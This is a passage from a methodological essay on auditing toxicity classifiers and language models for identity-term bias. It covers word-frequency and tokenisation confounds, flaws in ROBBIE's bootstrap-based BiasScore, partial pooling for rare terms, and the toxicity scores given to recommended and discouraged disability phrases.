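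Similar tests on two tasks that don't involve offence show that word frequency can sway a model's judgement. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) uses pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, and ranks the pairs by how much more frequent the differing words are in the correct sentence. It measures a model's frequency bias as its accuracy on the top third of the pairs minus its accuracy on the bottom third. This bias was as high as 13.7 percentage points for standard models. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models judging whether one sentence follows from another make more mistakes when word frequency points to the wrong answer.

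### What first names add

There are too few identity terms for researchers to vary a term's frequency while holding the group constant. First names are much more plentiful. They don't state anyone's race or gender, but official records show who has them, so researchers can collect dozens of names with similar demographic associations and very different frequencies. The studies of names described here measured how models represent names internally, or which words and answers the models associate with them. None measured toxicity scores, so any implication for toxicity classifiers is an inference.

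Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 American first names in BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet. They labelled each name by the race and gender of most of its bearers and counted how often it appeared in copies or approximations of the models' training text. Frequency differed sharply between demographic groups. In Wikipedia, the median white male name occurred 28,455 times and the median Black female name 1,566 times. BERT's tokeniser kept 62% of white male names whole but only 8% of Black female names. A researcher who compares typical names from these two groups is therefore also comparing a common word with a rare one, and usually a whole word with one that the tokeniser has split.

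A name's pleasantness score is its average similarity to words like "love" minus its average similarity to words like "hatred", divided by the standard deviation of the similarities. Among non-white names in BERT, the rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49, so rarer names tended to score as less pleasant. The paper's summary reports this figure, which comes from 25-word lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. With 8-word lists, the correlation in the same model was −0.02. Across all four models and both list lengths, the next highest value was 0.23, for T5, and five of the eight were within 0.03 of zero. These results are too inconsistent to support a general rule that language models associate rare names with unpleasantness.

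Gender associations in BERT showed the opposite pattern. The more common a woman's name was, the more strongly the model associated it with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.55 between frequency and the career association). Common names give a model more chances to learn a stereotype, much as "gay" appeared often enough in the Wikipedia comments for a model to associate it with insults.

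The most consistent result in Wolfe and Caliskan concerns context. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor", put every other name in its place, and compared the model's vectors for the same name across the sentences. A name's self-similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of sentences:

s(w) = 1/(n² − n) × Σ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

A self-similarity of 1 would mean that the surrounding words don't change the direction of the name's vector. Rarer names had higher self-similarity in every layer examined and in all four models, with correlations between frequency and self-similarity ranging from −0.52 to −0.76. If the same holds for identity terms, a rare term's vector is much the same in a friendly sentence as in a hostile one, and the friendly words do less to correct it. This would help explain why some harmless sentences score too high, though nobody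 has tested it on a toxicity classifier.

The paper also claimed that models overfit rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they occurred. The main support was a correlation between a name's frequency and how much its representation changes from the model's first layer to later ones. Wolfe (2022) withdrew that result in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* because the code had transposed a matrix by mistake, and no significant correlation remained after the correction. The self-similarity figures don't depend on the faulty calculation, but without the layer comparison they can't show whether a rare name's vector is fixed because the model learned too much from a few examples or too little.

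### Changing one property at a time

Correlations like these can't fully separate rarity from demographics. The rarest non-white names may also be the most distinctively non-white, so a model biased against that association would appear to be biased against rarity. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, addressed part of the problem by sorting names into 24 groups by race or ethnicity (four categories), gender (two) and length (one, two or three subwords in BERT's tokeniser). They found 30 names for each group except the Asian groups with three subwords, where names were scarce, and used 686 names in total.

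They tested these names on multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer shouldn't depend on what anyone is called. They generated a large number of wrong answers and recorded how often the model chose those containing a given word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for example, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", or about 3.4%. Repeating this for several hundred words produces a profile of the words the model associates with each name. The experiment used about 4.8 million questions.

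To compare two groups, An and Rudinger averaged the profiles of three random names from each and assigned every name to the closer average. If the model treated the groups alike, about half of the assignments would be right. In BERT, nearly all of them were right for almost every pair of groups, but the method couldn't tell single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. The profiles of white and Black women's names differed even when every name was a single token, so length alone doesn't explain the differences between groups. One-token and three-token names of Black women also differed, so something connected with length has its own effect. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

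An accuracy near 100% means that two groups differ reliably, which can happen even if every difference is tiny. It doesn't show whether the model represents the longer names more negatively. Length is also confounded with frequency, because names with several subwords are mostly rare and the groups weren't matched on how often the names occur in text. The experiment therefore separates the effect of demographics from the combined effect of rarity and being split into subwords. This is still useful, because an auditor's first task is usually to separate a group's reputation from everything else about its name.

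An and Rudinger also tried to remove the differences by retraining BERT on a dataset 16 times as large, in which names from all the groups appeared equally often, but this had little effect. They concluded that the model acquires its associations mainly in pre-training, which fits what Steed and colleagues found when they deleted identity terms from toxicity data.

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (September 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei extended this work to current models. They ran 497,583 first names through the tokenisers of 12 models, including GPT-5, Llama and Qwen. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names with clear demographic associations, 65% of white men's names were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12% of Black women's.

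Some of that gap remained after they adjusted for length and for how many people have the name. The odds that a Black-associated name was a single token were 0.42 times those of a comparable white-associated name, and the odds for men's names were 3.36 times those for women's. But the name counts came mainly from Florida's voter register, and tokenisers are trained on text. Two names may be equally common among voters while one appears far more often in print because politicians or athletes have it. Part of the adjusted gap may therefore still reflect how often the names appear in text.

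For a closer comparison they paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens in the same racial and gender group. A lower match score means a better pair:

|Δ log(count)| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ.

Suppose one name has 400 bearers and 6 letters, and 80% of its bearers belong to its main racial group and 98% to its main gender. Another name with the same first letter has 500 bearers and 7 letters, with shares of 75% and 96%. Using natural logarithms, the difference in bearers adds 0.22 to the pair's score. The differences in length, racial share and gender share add 0.25, 0.08 and 0.03, for a total of about 0.58. The 25 best pairs from each of eight groups gave 200 pairs, with half used to set up the measurement and half for the actual test.

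The researchers gave three models a short description of a person, such as a fellowship applicant, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". They then computed a weighted sum of the probabilities of certain adjectives at a middle layer, with weights such as 5.00 for "excellent" and 0.94 for "promising". The single-token names scored 0.131 higher on average, equivalent to moving 2.6 percentage points of probability onto "excellent". Nearly all of this came from Qwen, where the gap was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral.

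The models seem to have connected single-token names more strongly with whatever the description was about, good or bad. In a medical version of the task, where the weights favoured words like "ill" and "worried", these names again scored higher, so their higher scores are not evidence of a general positive bias. Weaker associations for rare identity terms would likewise fit the HolisticBias scores for "I hate", in which an unknown word counts for less.

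The internal differences mostly didn't appear in the models' output. When Nayeem and Rafiei applied the same weights to the final next-word probabilities, the gap for the fellowship was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the gaps for hiring and medical concern reversed. Only the gap for loan applications kept its direction. A difference in how a model represents two words internally therefore doesn't reliably predict even the direction of the difference in its answers, so an audit of toxicity scores has to measure the scores directly.

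In an October 2026 experiment, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found no effect of token count on which names models chose. They asked five small models 300,000 times which of two names fitted better in a sentence such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday". The models tended to prefer popular names, women's names and names typical of older people, but the names they chose most often had no fewer tokens than the rest. This doesn't rule out an effect for rare names, since every name was among the 500 most popular for its gender and decade. The researchers also judged the effect of token count from a chart and left it out of their statistical model.

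Names can also differ for reasons unrelated to rarity or demographics. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, found that language models often continued "Donald is a" more negatively than the same phrase with other names, apparently because of Donald Trump. Matching names on frequency, length and demographics can't remove an association like this. It averages out only over many names, so someone auditing a single identity term can't rely on averaging to remove it.

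### Matching an identity term

The same approach works for an identity term with a few changes. The auditor looks for comparison words that are about as frequent as the term, break into the same number of subwords and fit the same slot in the sentence. The auditor leaves race and gender shares out of the match score, because the comparison is meant to test the effect of the group. For "androgynous", suitable comparisons would be equally uncommon adjectives for people that name no group and aren't insulting. If these also score around 75% in "I love [term people]", the score for "androgynous" isn't evidence of bias against androgynous people. If they score around 25%, rarity and length can't explain the higher score for "androgynous".

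Invented words make a useful second comparison because they have no meaning and an auditor can generate as many as necessary. Each one should be absent from a large sample of text, a check that would have excluded "tannin", and should split into as many subwords as the identity term. Both comparisons need hateful templates as well as harmless ones.

An auditor should measure word frequency in text that resembles the classifier's pre-training data, and count subwords with the classifier's own tokeniser. For a closed service such as Perspective, the auditor can only approximate the frequencies and may be unable to obtain the tokeniser. Small changes in capitalisation or spacing can also alter the match. In GPT-5's tokeniser, 13,575 of the names were a single token in at least one of eight variants of capitalisation and spacing, but only 6,769 were a single token in the form they normally take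 in the middle of a sentence. "Deaf" and "deaf" may also be different inputs, so the auditor has to match each term in the exact form used in the test sentence.

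## Term counts and confidence bands in the ROBBIE benchmark

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues at Meta, 2023) includes counts of identity terms in four large bodies of text, which can help an auditor find comparison words of similar frequency. It also includes confidence bands for the groups that fared worst in language models' output, which show how far a measured rate could be off by chance.

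### What ROBBIE measures

ROBBIE tests language models and uses classifiers only to label their output. A model gets the beginning of a text, such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as", and continues it. A classifier then checks whether the continuation is toxic or, for some prompts, shows negative regard, meaning a lack of respect for the person described. A group's rate is the share of continuations about it that the classifier labels as toxic or negative. Esiobu and colleagues tested five families of models (GPT-2, OPT, BlenderBot 3, BLOOM and LLaMa) on six sets of prompts. The largest set, HolisticBiasR, has 214,460 prompts, made by putting the identity terms from HolisticBias into the templates of an older dataset called Regard.

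A high rate of flagged continuations may come from the language model, the classifier or the term. The model may write something nasty about gay people, or it may write something harmless that the classifier flags because it mentions them. When human raters judged negative regard, their answers correlated with the classifier's at only 0.46 for BlenderBot 3 and 0.42 for GPT-2. Some terms are also negative in themselves. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, continued prompts about "hideous" people negatively about half the time, and ROBBIE lists "hideous" as the most marginalised group in its body-type category. But the word "hideous" makes the prompt negative before the model adds anything.

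### Counting terms in pre-training text

Esiobu and colleagues counted the documents in which each HolisticBias term appears at least once. Multiplying their percentages by the size of each corpus gives approximate numbers for "transgender":

| Corpus | Documents | Share with "transgender" | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 641.9 million | 0.30% | 1.9 million |
| OpenWebText2 (web pages) | 16.6 million | 0.54% | 90,000 |
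| English Wikipedia | 5.9 million | 0.12% | 7,000 |
| Hacker News | 0.8 million | 0.06% | 490 |

A word that appeared in only about 26 of the comments used to train the 2018 classifier appears in nearly two million of the web documents used for pre-training.

The count for one term is a poor measure of how often people write about a group. "Female" appears in more of the Common Crawl documents than "male" (3.49% versus 2.70%), but forms of "he" appear in more than forms of "she" (47.9% versus 26.6%). Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers mention that someone is female more often because they treat male as the default.

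Esiobu and colleagues found no strong evidence that a model's bias follows term frequency, but their comparison had little chance of finding any. For gender, race, religion and age, they compared the bias that Smith and colleagues had measured in two chatbots with how widely term frequencies vary within the category. With only four categories, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The chatbots were also trained on different text from that used to count the terms, as Esiobu and colleagues acknowledge. The spread of frequencies within a category doesn't show whether its rarer terms fare worse, which would require comparing individual terms.

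In ROBBIE's rankings of individual terms, "Bahá'í", "Jain" and "Zoroastrian" are repeatedly among the religious adjectives with the least negative regard, and none of them is among the ten most common religious terms. "Black", which is very common, is often among the racial terms with the most negative regard. This is the opposite of what one would expect if rarity caused negative text, and it resembles the low "I hate" scores for invented words. But "Satanist" is also missing from the list of common terms and has a very high rate of negative regard, so what people say about a group probably matters more than how often they name it.

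*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) avoids the mismatch between corpora by comparing a medical language model with its own training text, a collection of hospital notes. For each word and patient group, it calculates

frequency = 10,000 × (occurrences of the word in the group's notes) / (all tokens in those notes).

If a word occurs 30 times in 100,000 tokens about one group and 40 times in 200,000 tokens about another, its frequencies are 3 and 2 per 10,000 tokens. If the model also favours the word for the first group, the audit classes the result as a reflection of the training text. If the model favours it for the second group, the audit classes the result as a contradiction, which frequency can't explain.

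### What a frequency report should contain

Other people can use a term count only if they know the corpus, the matching rule, the senses of the word, the raw count and the toxic share.

ROBBIE gives a weighted average of 2.72% for "male", but the highest share in any of the four listed corpora is 2.70%. A weighted average can't be higher than every value that goes into it, so this one probably includes text that the table leaves out.

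The matching rule can change what a label means. AdvPromptSet, another ROBBIE prompt set, contains sentences from Jigsaw's comment datasets, with labels for the groups they mention that were assigned with the help of automatically generated word lists. The list for "female" includes "woman", but the list for "male" omits "man". The list for "physical disability" includes "ability", a word that usually has nothing to do with disability.

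Some identity terms have other meanings. Esiobu and colleagues suspect that "white" and "black" often refer to colours, and "pan" is also a cooking pot. In their results, "pan" and "ace" tend to have lower rates of negative regard than "pansexual" and "asexual". Other meanings could explain that difference, since a model may not interpret "pan" as a sexual orientation.

A percentage without a raw count doesn't show how few prompts it may be based on. AdvPromptSet lists 13.33% of its prompts for "other sexual orientation" as toxic, which is 2 of 15. For "bisexual", the figure is 15.89%, or 51 of 321.

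These toxic shares come from a classifier, so they aren't independent evidence of label skew. If the classifier scores text containing "bisexual" as too toxic, the toxic share for that term will be too high as well. Toxicity figures for an entire corpus don't solve this. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that the BabyLM corpus, a collection for training small models, is more toxic than a reconstruction of BERT's training text and that Jewish terms are barely present in either. Those figures don't show whether the few passages that mention Jewish people are among the toxic ones.

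A usable entry for "bisexual" might include the fact that the term appears in 38 of 127,820 Wikipedia comments, counting whole-word matches in any capitalisation, and that human raters marked one of the 38 as toxic. It might also give the number of those comments that are about bisexual flowers.

### How ROBBIE calculates a BiasScore

BiasScore is the percentage of groups in a prompt set that fail the following test:

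1. Calculate the background rate, which is the model's share of negative responses over the whole set.
2. Calculate the same share for each group.
3. Draw a random sample of the same size from the group's own responses, putting each one back after drawing it, and calculate the rate again. After 10,000 repetitions of this procedure, called the bootstrap, the middle 95% of the rates form the group's confidence band.
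4. Clear the group if the upper end of its band lies below the background rate. Otherwise, count it as biased.

A group can therefore fail because the model treats it badly or because there are too few prompts to tell. For a group with rate p and n prompts, the upper end of the band is roughly

p + 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the background is 10% and a group's rate is 8%. With 50 prompts, the upper end of the group's confidence band is about 15.5%, so the group counts as biased even though its measured rate is below the background. With 2,000 prompts, the upper end is 9.2%, so the group does not count as biased. A group at 8% would need about 700 prompts to avoid being counted as biased.

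If a model treated all groups identically, the upper end of a group's band would fall below the background only about 2.5% of the time, even with large samples, so the model's BiasScore would be about 97.5%. By contrast, a model that responds negatively to five groups 8% of the time and to a sixth 20% of the time has a background of 10% if each group has the same number of prompts. With enough prompts, its BiasScore is 16.7%, because only the sixth group's band reaches above the background. Esiobu and colleagues describe a BiasScore of zero as ideal, but the groups can't all be below their own average if they make up the whole prompt set.

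The eight invented words from HolisticBias show this happening. For OPT-1.3B, seven of the eight (87.5%) counted as biased, compared with 81% of all terms in HolisticBiasR. The invented word with the highest rate had a band from 24.7% to 35.9%, and the background was 30.1%. For GPT2-XL, two of the eight counted as biased, compared with 67% of all terms, so something other than unfamiliarity must explain why most of those terms counted as biased. The model's highest band for an invented word, 12.5% to 21.9%, was centred below the background of 18.5%.

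Small prompt sets add a further problem, because their scores can only move in large steps. The published scores fit these numbers of groups:

| Prompt set | Groups | Change in BiasScore from one group |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 6 | 16.7 points |
| ToxiGen v2 | 14 | 7.1 points |
| AdvPromptSet | 24 | 4.2 points |
| BOLD | 25 | 4.0 points |
| HolisticBiasR | 774 | 0.13 points |

Esiobu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to GPT2-XL's prompts to make its output less biased. On Regard, this reduced the overall rate of negative responses from 25.1% to 20.3% and lowered the confidence band for the worst-treated group from 31–38% to 21–27%. But the BiasScore rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, because one more group failed when measured against the lower background rate.

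The overall BiasScore weights each prompt set by its number of groups, so HolisticBiasR, with 774 of the 843 groups, gets 92% of the weight, and the six Regard groups barely affect the score.

### Terms with ten prompts

HolisticBiasR tests some terms with far more prompts than others. The bounds are multiples of 1/320 for "hideous" and 1/10 for "an addict", which suggests that "hideous" has 320 prompts and "an addict" has ten. "Hideous" is combined with many nouns, as in "hideous grandmother", while "an addict" is used without another noun. If every term has either 10 or 320 prompts, the total number of prompts implies that about 107 of the 774 terms have only ten.

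A group with ten responses from GPT2-XL passes under the bootstrap only if none of them is negative. One negative response raises the upper end of the band to 30%, well above the background of 18.5%. Ten harmless responses give a band from 0% to 0%, because resampling can't produce a negative response that isn't in the sample. But a group with a true rate of 25% has a 6% chance of getting ten harmless responses (0.75¹⁰), and it would then pass with no apparent uncertainty. Wilson's formula, used for the Wikipedia terms' intervals, gives 0% to 28% for the same data, so the group would fail.

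The bootstrap also gives a band of zero width when every response is negative. After Esiobu and colleagues applied a technique for suppressing toxic output to BlenderBot 3, the group with the most negative regard was "a Mormon", with a band from 100% to 100%. They ran this test on a random tenth of the prompts, so perhaps only one prompt about "a Mormon" was left. Wilson's formula gives a band from 21% to 100% for one negative response out of one.

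These are extreme cases of a general weakness. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests for which they knew the true rate. Bootstrap bands from 10,000 resamples and bands from the normal approximation both contained the true rate less often than they should have. With 100 questions, the normal-approximation bands contained it only 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. Taking more resamples doesn't add data. Wilson's formula and a simple Bayesian method did much better at small sample sizes. For 4 negative responses out of 50, Wilson's band runs from 3% to 19%, while the band in the earlier example ended at about 15.5%.

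The software presented in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. This rule would prevent the false certainty about "a Mormon", but it would also remove the rarest terms from an audit.

### Why gaps look larger in small samples

ROBBIE names the term with the highest rate in HolisticBiasR for 17 combinations of model and settings. In 16 of them, the term's confidence band suggests it had ten prompts or fewer. Many of these terms, such as "a felon" and "a drug addict", tend to lead to negative text anyway, but small samples also produce extreme rates by chance. For the largest BlenderBot 3 model, the top term is "a Jew", with a band from 60% to 100%. "Jewish" isn't among the five religious adjectives with the highest rates in that model. The noun may sound harsher than the adjective, or the ten responses may have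 been unusually negative by chance.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, work out how much chance adds to the differences between groups. Measured rates vary because the true rates differ and because each measurement contains random error, so on average

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance.

In one of their simulations, a classifier is right 80% of the time for each of 100 groups, with 50 people per group. The true variance between groups is zero, but the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst groups would typically be about 28 points apart. Chance also inflates other common measures, such as the gap between the highest and lowest rates or the average distance from the mean. It inflates the sums of differences that Dixon and colleagues used as well, but with about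 1,500 template sentences per term, it can't have added much.

Subtracting the average sampling variance corrects the estimate but not the bootstrap band around it, because the bootstrap resamples data that already contain random error and adds about the same amount again. In 1,000 simulations with equal groups, the bands never included the true value of zero, with or without this correction. When Lum and colleagues subtracted both portions of error, 99.7% of the bands included it. When the groups' true accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, the share of bands that included the true value was 15% without correction, 68% with one correction and 95% with both.

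The correction can remove an apparent difference between groups. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, and compared how often it recognised high earners of different races and ages. The uncorrected bands indicated clear differences between groups, but the corrected bands included zero, which is consistent with no difference.

In a similar case in ROBBIE, Esiobu and colleagues report significantly more toxic output for toxic prompts labeled "transgender" and "homosexual" than for those with other pairs of gender and sexuality labels. GPT2-XL gave toxic responses to 28 of 44 such prompts (64%) and to 83 of 166 labeled "female" and "homosexual" (50%). The difference may be real, but these prompts don't establish it, because a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal.

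### Borrowing information from other terms

Partial pooling is a way to keep rare terms in an audit without taking their raw rates at face value. It moves each estimate towards the average of all the terms, and moves it further when the term has less data. In the simple version described by Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, the pooled estimate is

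w × (term's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across terms, and σ is the sampling error of this term's rate. Suppose the average rate is 18%, τ is 5 percentage points, and half of a term's prompts get negative responses. With ten prompts, σ is about 12 points, w is 0.14, and the pooled estimate is 23%. With 320 prompts, σ is about 2 points, w is 0.84, and the estimate is 45%.

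Gelman and colleagues illustrate the effect with an experiment on test coaching in eight schools. One school had a raw gain of 28 points with a standard error of 15, and pooling reduced the gain to 11. Another had a raw loss of 3 points, which pooling changed to a gain of 6. They then simulated schools with small true differences. Without pooling, 7% of the comparisons between schools were statistically significant, and more than a third of those had the wrong sign. With pooling, only 0.5% were significant, and about a tenth of those had the wrong sign.

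Pooling can hide a group that the model treats much worse than the rest, and this risk is greatest for the groups with the least data. In the example with ten prompts, the pooled band runs from about 14% to 32%. If the term's true rate is 50%, the band misses it because the calculation assumes that rates so far from the average almost never occur.

The pull from pooling weakens as data accumulate, which answers part of the objection. When Gelman and colleagues cut one site in a study of infant health from 138 children to 30, or enlarged it to 300 by resampling, the amount of pooling changed drastically. In another example, they recommend a distribution with heavier tails, which leaves more room for large effects.

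The model can also pool a term with related terms and still let it differ from them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for combinations of race, gender and age. In a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 are female and 620 of them are over 80, but only 6 of those are Hispanic. The regression estimates the error rate for these six partly from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. It also includes an interaction term for each combination, so a subgroup's estimate can differ from what race, gender and age separately predict if the data are strong enough. Herlihy and colleagues found this considerably more accurate than estimating each subgroup separately, especially for small groups. They point out that evaluators otherwise tend to drop such groups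 or merge them into "other", which hides an outlier more thoroughly than pooling does.

For an identity term, the statistical model could use the category, part of speech and frequency, plus an adjustment for the term itself. An auditor should publish the raw count next to the pooled estimate so that readers can spot a suspicious term even when the model has pulled its estimate towards the average. If 5 of 10 responses are negative, the auditor should collect more. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that pools related results and keeps testing each item until its confidence band is narrow enough. Organisations that test the same model can also pool summary statistics from their separate datasets, as *SureMap* (2024) proposes.

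### More templates don't add more words

An auditor can easily write another hundred templates for "blicket" and narrow the band for that word. But the new templates would provide little information about unfamiliar words in general, because they all share whatever is peculiar to "blicket". Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests with several questions about one passage. A hard passage tends to produce wrong answers to all its questions, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than one question about each of ten passages.

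For W words with T prompts each, the variance of the average rate is roughly

τ²/W + s²/(W × T),

where τ is again the standard deviation between words and s² is the variance of a single response. More templates shrink only the second part. With eight invented words, 320 prompts each, a rate of 18% and a τ of 5 points, the standard error is 1.92 points. Doubling the templates reduces it to 1.85, and no number of templates can bring it below 1.77. Doubling the words reduces it to 1.36.

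Repeated answers to one prompt have the same limitation. Regard has ten prompts per group, one from each template, and judging by its published bounds, about 1,000 responses per group, or 100 per prompt. If the bootstrap treats these responses as independent, its bands mainly reflect variation in how a model completes those ten prompts. Resampling whole templates would also account for the choice of templates, but ten are too few for a reliable band.

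Comparing two terms within each template removes some of this noise, because the wording raises or lowers both terms' rates. An auditor can subtract the rate for an invented word from the rate for "androgynous" in every template and put a confidence band around the average difference.

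## Discouraged disability words and reclaimed slurs

A high toxicity score for a friendly sentence containing the made-up word "blicket" is a mistake, because nobody takes offence at the word. But "cripple" can offend, so a classifier has some reason to score it higher than "wheelchair user", and the auditor has to work out how much of the difference is justified.

### Phrases that style guides recommend and discourage

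*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) lists 56 English phrases for disabled people, of which 22 are classed as recommended and 34 as discouraged. The classification is based on guidelines from the Anti-Defamation League, the ADA National Network and SIGACCESS, a computing society's accessibility group.

The researchers then took 1,000 random Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each phrase. They measured how much each replacement changed Perspective's toxicity score for the sentence. On average, recommended phrases raised the score by 0.007 and discouraged phrases by 0.057.

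| Category | Recommended | Change | Discouraged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | a deaf person; a person who is deaf | +0.03 | the deaf; a deaf mute person; a deaf and dumb person | +0.12 |
| Sight | a blind person | +0.04 | a sight deficient person; a person with sight problems | +0.03 |
| Unspecified | a person with a disability | 0.00 | the disabled; a disabled, differently abled, handi-capable, crippled or deformed person; a cripple | +0.04 |
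| Mobility | a wheelchair user; a person in a wheelchair; a person who walks with a limp | −0.01 | a person restricted or confined to a wheelchair; a wheelchair-bound, handicapped or lame person | +0.03 |
| Cerebral palsy | a person with cerebral palsy | −0.02 | a cerebral-palsied person | +0.08 |
| Mental health | a person with a mental illness, depression, schizophrenia or a mental health disability | +0.02 | an insane person; an emotionally disturbed person | +0.07 |
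| Epilepsy | a person with epilepsy | −0.01 | an epileptic person | +0.02 |
| Physical | a person with spinal curvature, paraplegia or quadriplegia | 0.00 | a paraplegic; a quadriplegic; a physically challenged or hunchbacked person | +0.02 |
| Chronic illness | a person who is chronically ill | +0.03 | an invalid | +0.01 |
| Short stature | a short-statured person; a little person | +0.02 | a midget; a dwarf | +0.06 |
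| Cognitive | a person with dyslexia or ADHD | 0.00 | a retarded, deranged, deviant or demented person; a slow learner | +0.12 |
| Down's syndrome | a person with Down's syndrome | +0.02 | a mongoloid | +0.14 |

Some recommended phrases raise the score too, though by no more than 0.04 in any category. The examples at the start of the paper show much larger increases. Perspective gave "I am a person" 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. Like "I am gay", these sentences contain few other words for the classifier to use. *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, adds that the same change in score can have different consequences depending on whether it takes a comment over a site's threshold. An increase of 0.36 will do that far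 more often than an increase of 0.03.

For mental illness, the labelled data suggest that label skew is a cause. Among 405,000 online comments that people had checked for mentions of disability, 4,889 mentioned mental illness, and 21% of those were toxic, compared with about 8% of the whole dataset. Each of the other types of disability had fewer than 100 comments, so sparsity is more likely to be the problem for those. Hutchinson and colleagues also compared comments that mention mental illness with comments that don't, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones in both groups. "Homeless", "guns" and "addicts" were still far more common in the first group, so mental illness comes up alongside grim subjects even after allowing for its higher share of toxic comments.

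### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Perspective could produce much of the gap between 0.007 and 0.057 just by recognising playground insults, without having learned which words offend disabled people. Recommended phrases are often longer, rarer or more clinical, like "a person with quadriplegia", while many discouraged ones are short, common and also used as insults. "Deaf and dumb", for example, contains the insult "dumb".

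In some categories, the two lists describe different people. For example, "a person with dyslexia" is not a polite form of "a deranged person". The five cognitive phrases make up 15% of the discouraged list but, judging by the category averages, account for nearly 30% of its total increase in score.

Categories with one recommended and one discouraged phrase are easier to interpret. "An epileptic person" scores only 0.03 higher than "a person with epilepsy". The gap for cerebral palsy is 0.10, but some of that may be because "cerebral-palsied" is an unfamiliar word. "An invalid" raises the score less than "a person who is chronically ill", perhaps because "invalid" usually means "not valid". The confound is reversed in the sight category, where the recommended phrase is short and common and the discouraged phrases are clumsy. The recommended phrase scores slightly higher there.

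Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) come closer to testing register in *Automated Ableism*. They took sentences about disability from Reddit and Twitter and replaced "disability" or "disabled" with either clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" and "visual impairment", or everyday terms: "autistic", "deaf", "blind", "physically handicapped" and "mentally handicapped". One version of the Toxic-BERT classifier gave the clinical sentences an average score of 0.10 and the everyday ones 0.48. A version trained on a later Jigsaw dataset gave 0.07 and 0.25. Ordinary adjectives such as "new" and "big" scored 0.07 and 0.04, so the clinical terms were close to neutral.

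The everyday group puts "deaf" and "blind", which the guidelines recommend, together with words that many people dislike. The paper reports only group averages, so "handicapped" might be responsible for most of the difference. The groups differ in grammar as well as style, because the clinical terms name conditions while the everyday ones describe people.

### Matching synonyms

A better test would use pairs of phrases that name the same people and have the same grammar, number of subwords and frequency. People from the group would rate how offensive each phrase is in each test sentence, without seeing the classifier's scores. Few pairs will match perfectly, but the auditor can estimate what the leftover differences contribute:

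score difference = b × (difference in offence) + c × (difference in log frequency) + d × (difference in length) + error.

Suppose a discouraged phrase is ten times as common as its recommended synonym, is equally long, and scores 0.12 higher for toxicity. If a tenfold increase in frequency adds 0.03 among pairs of terms that people find equally acceptable, about 0.09 is left for offensiveness to explain. Some of that 0.09 could still come from label skew, because people use offensive words in toxic comments. To estimate how much, the auditor needs pairs that people rate as similarly acceptable but that differ in the share of their comments labelled toxic.

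Toxicity and ableism may need separate ratings. The survey in *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) uses one scale from 1 to 10 for how toxic a comment is and another for how ableist it is. People might well rate "handi-capable" low for toxicity and high for ableism. A low toxicity score would then be correct, even though the guidelines discourage the word.

Having a language model do the rating would be cheaper. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants agreed as much with annotations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as with those by trained members of the disability community. But *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that the four models it tested tended to judge ableism towards autistic people by keywords, while human annotators considered context and who was speaking. A rater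 that relies on keywords is useless here, because the test is meant to check whether the classifier relies on them too.

Human raters also disagree about some phrases. When community experts reviewed the disability terms in HolisticBias, they marked "who is deaf" as "dispreferred", although Hutchinson and colleagues' guidelines recommend "a person who is deaf". The experts left "disabled" unlabeled, but the guidelines discourage "a disabled person". The experts also accepted "autistic" but not "with autism", whereas most of the phrases the guidelines recommend for other conditions put the person first. The experts and the guidelines both reject "wheelchair-bound".

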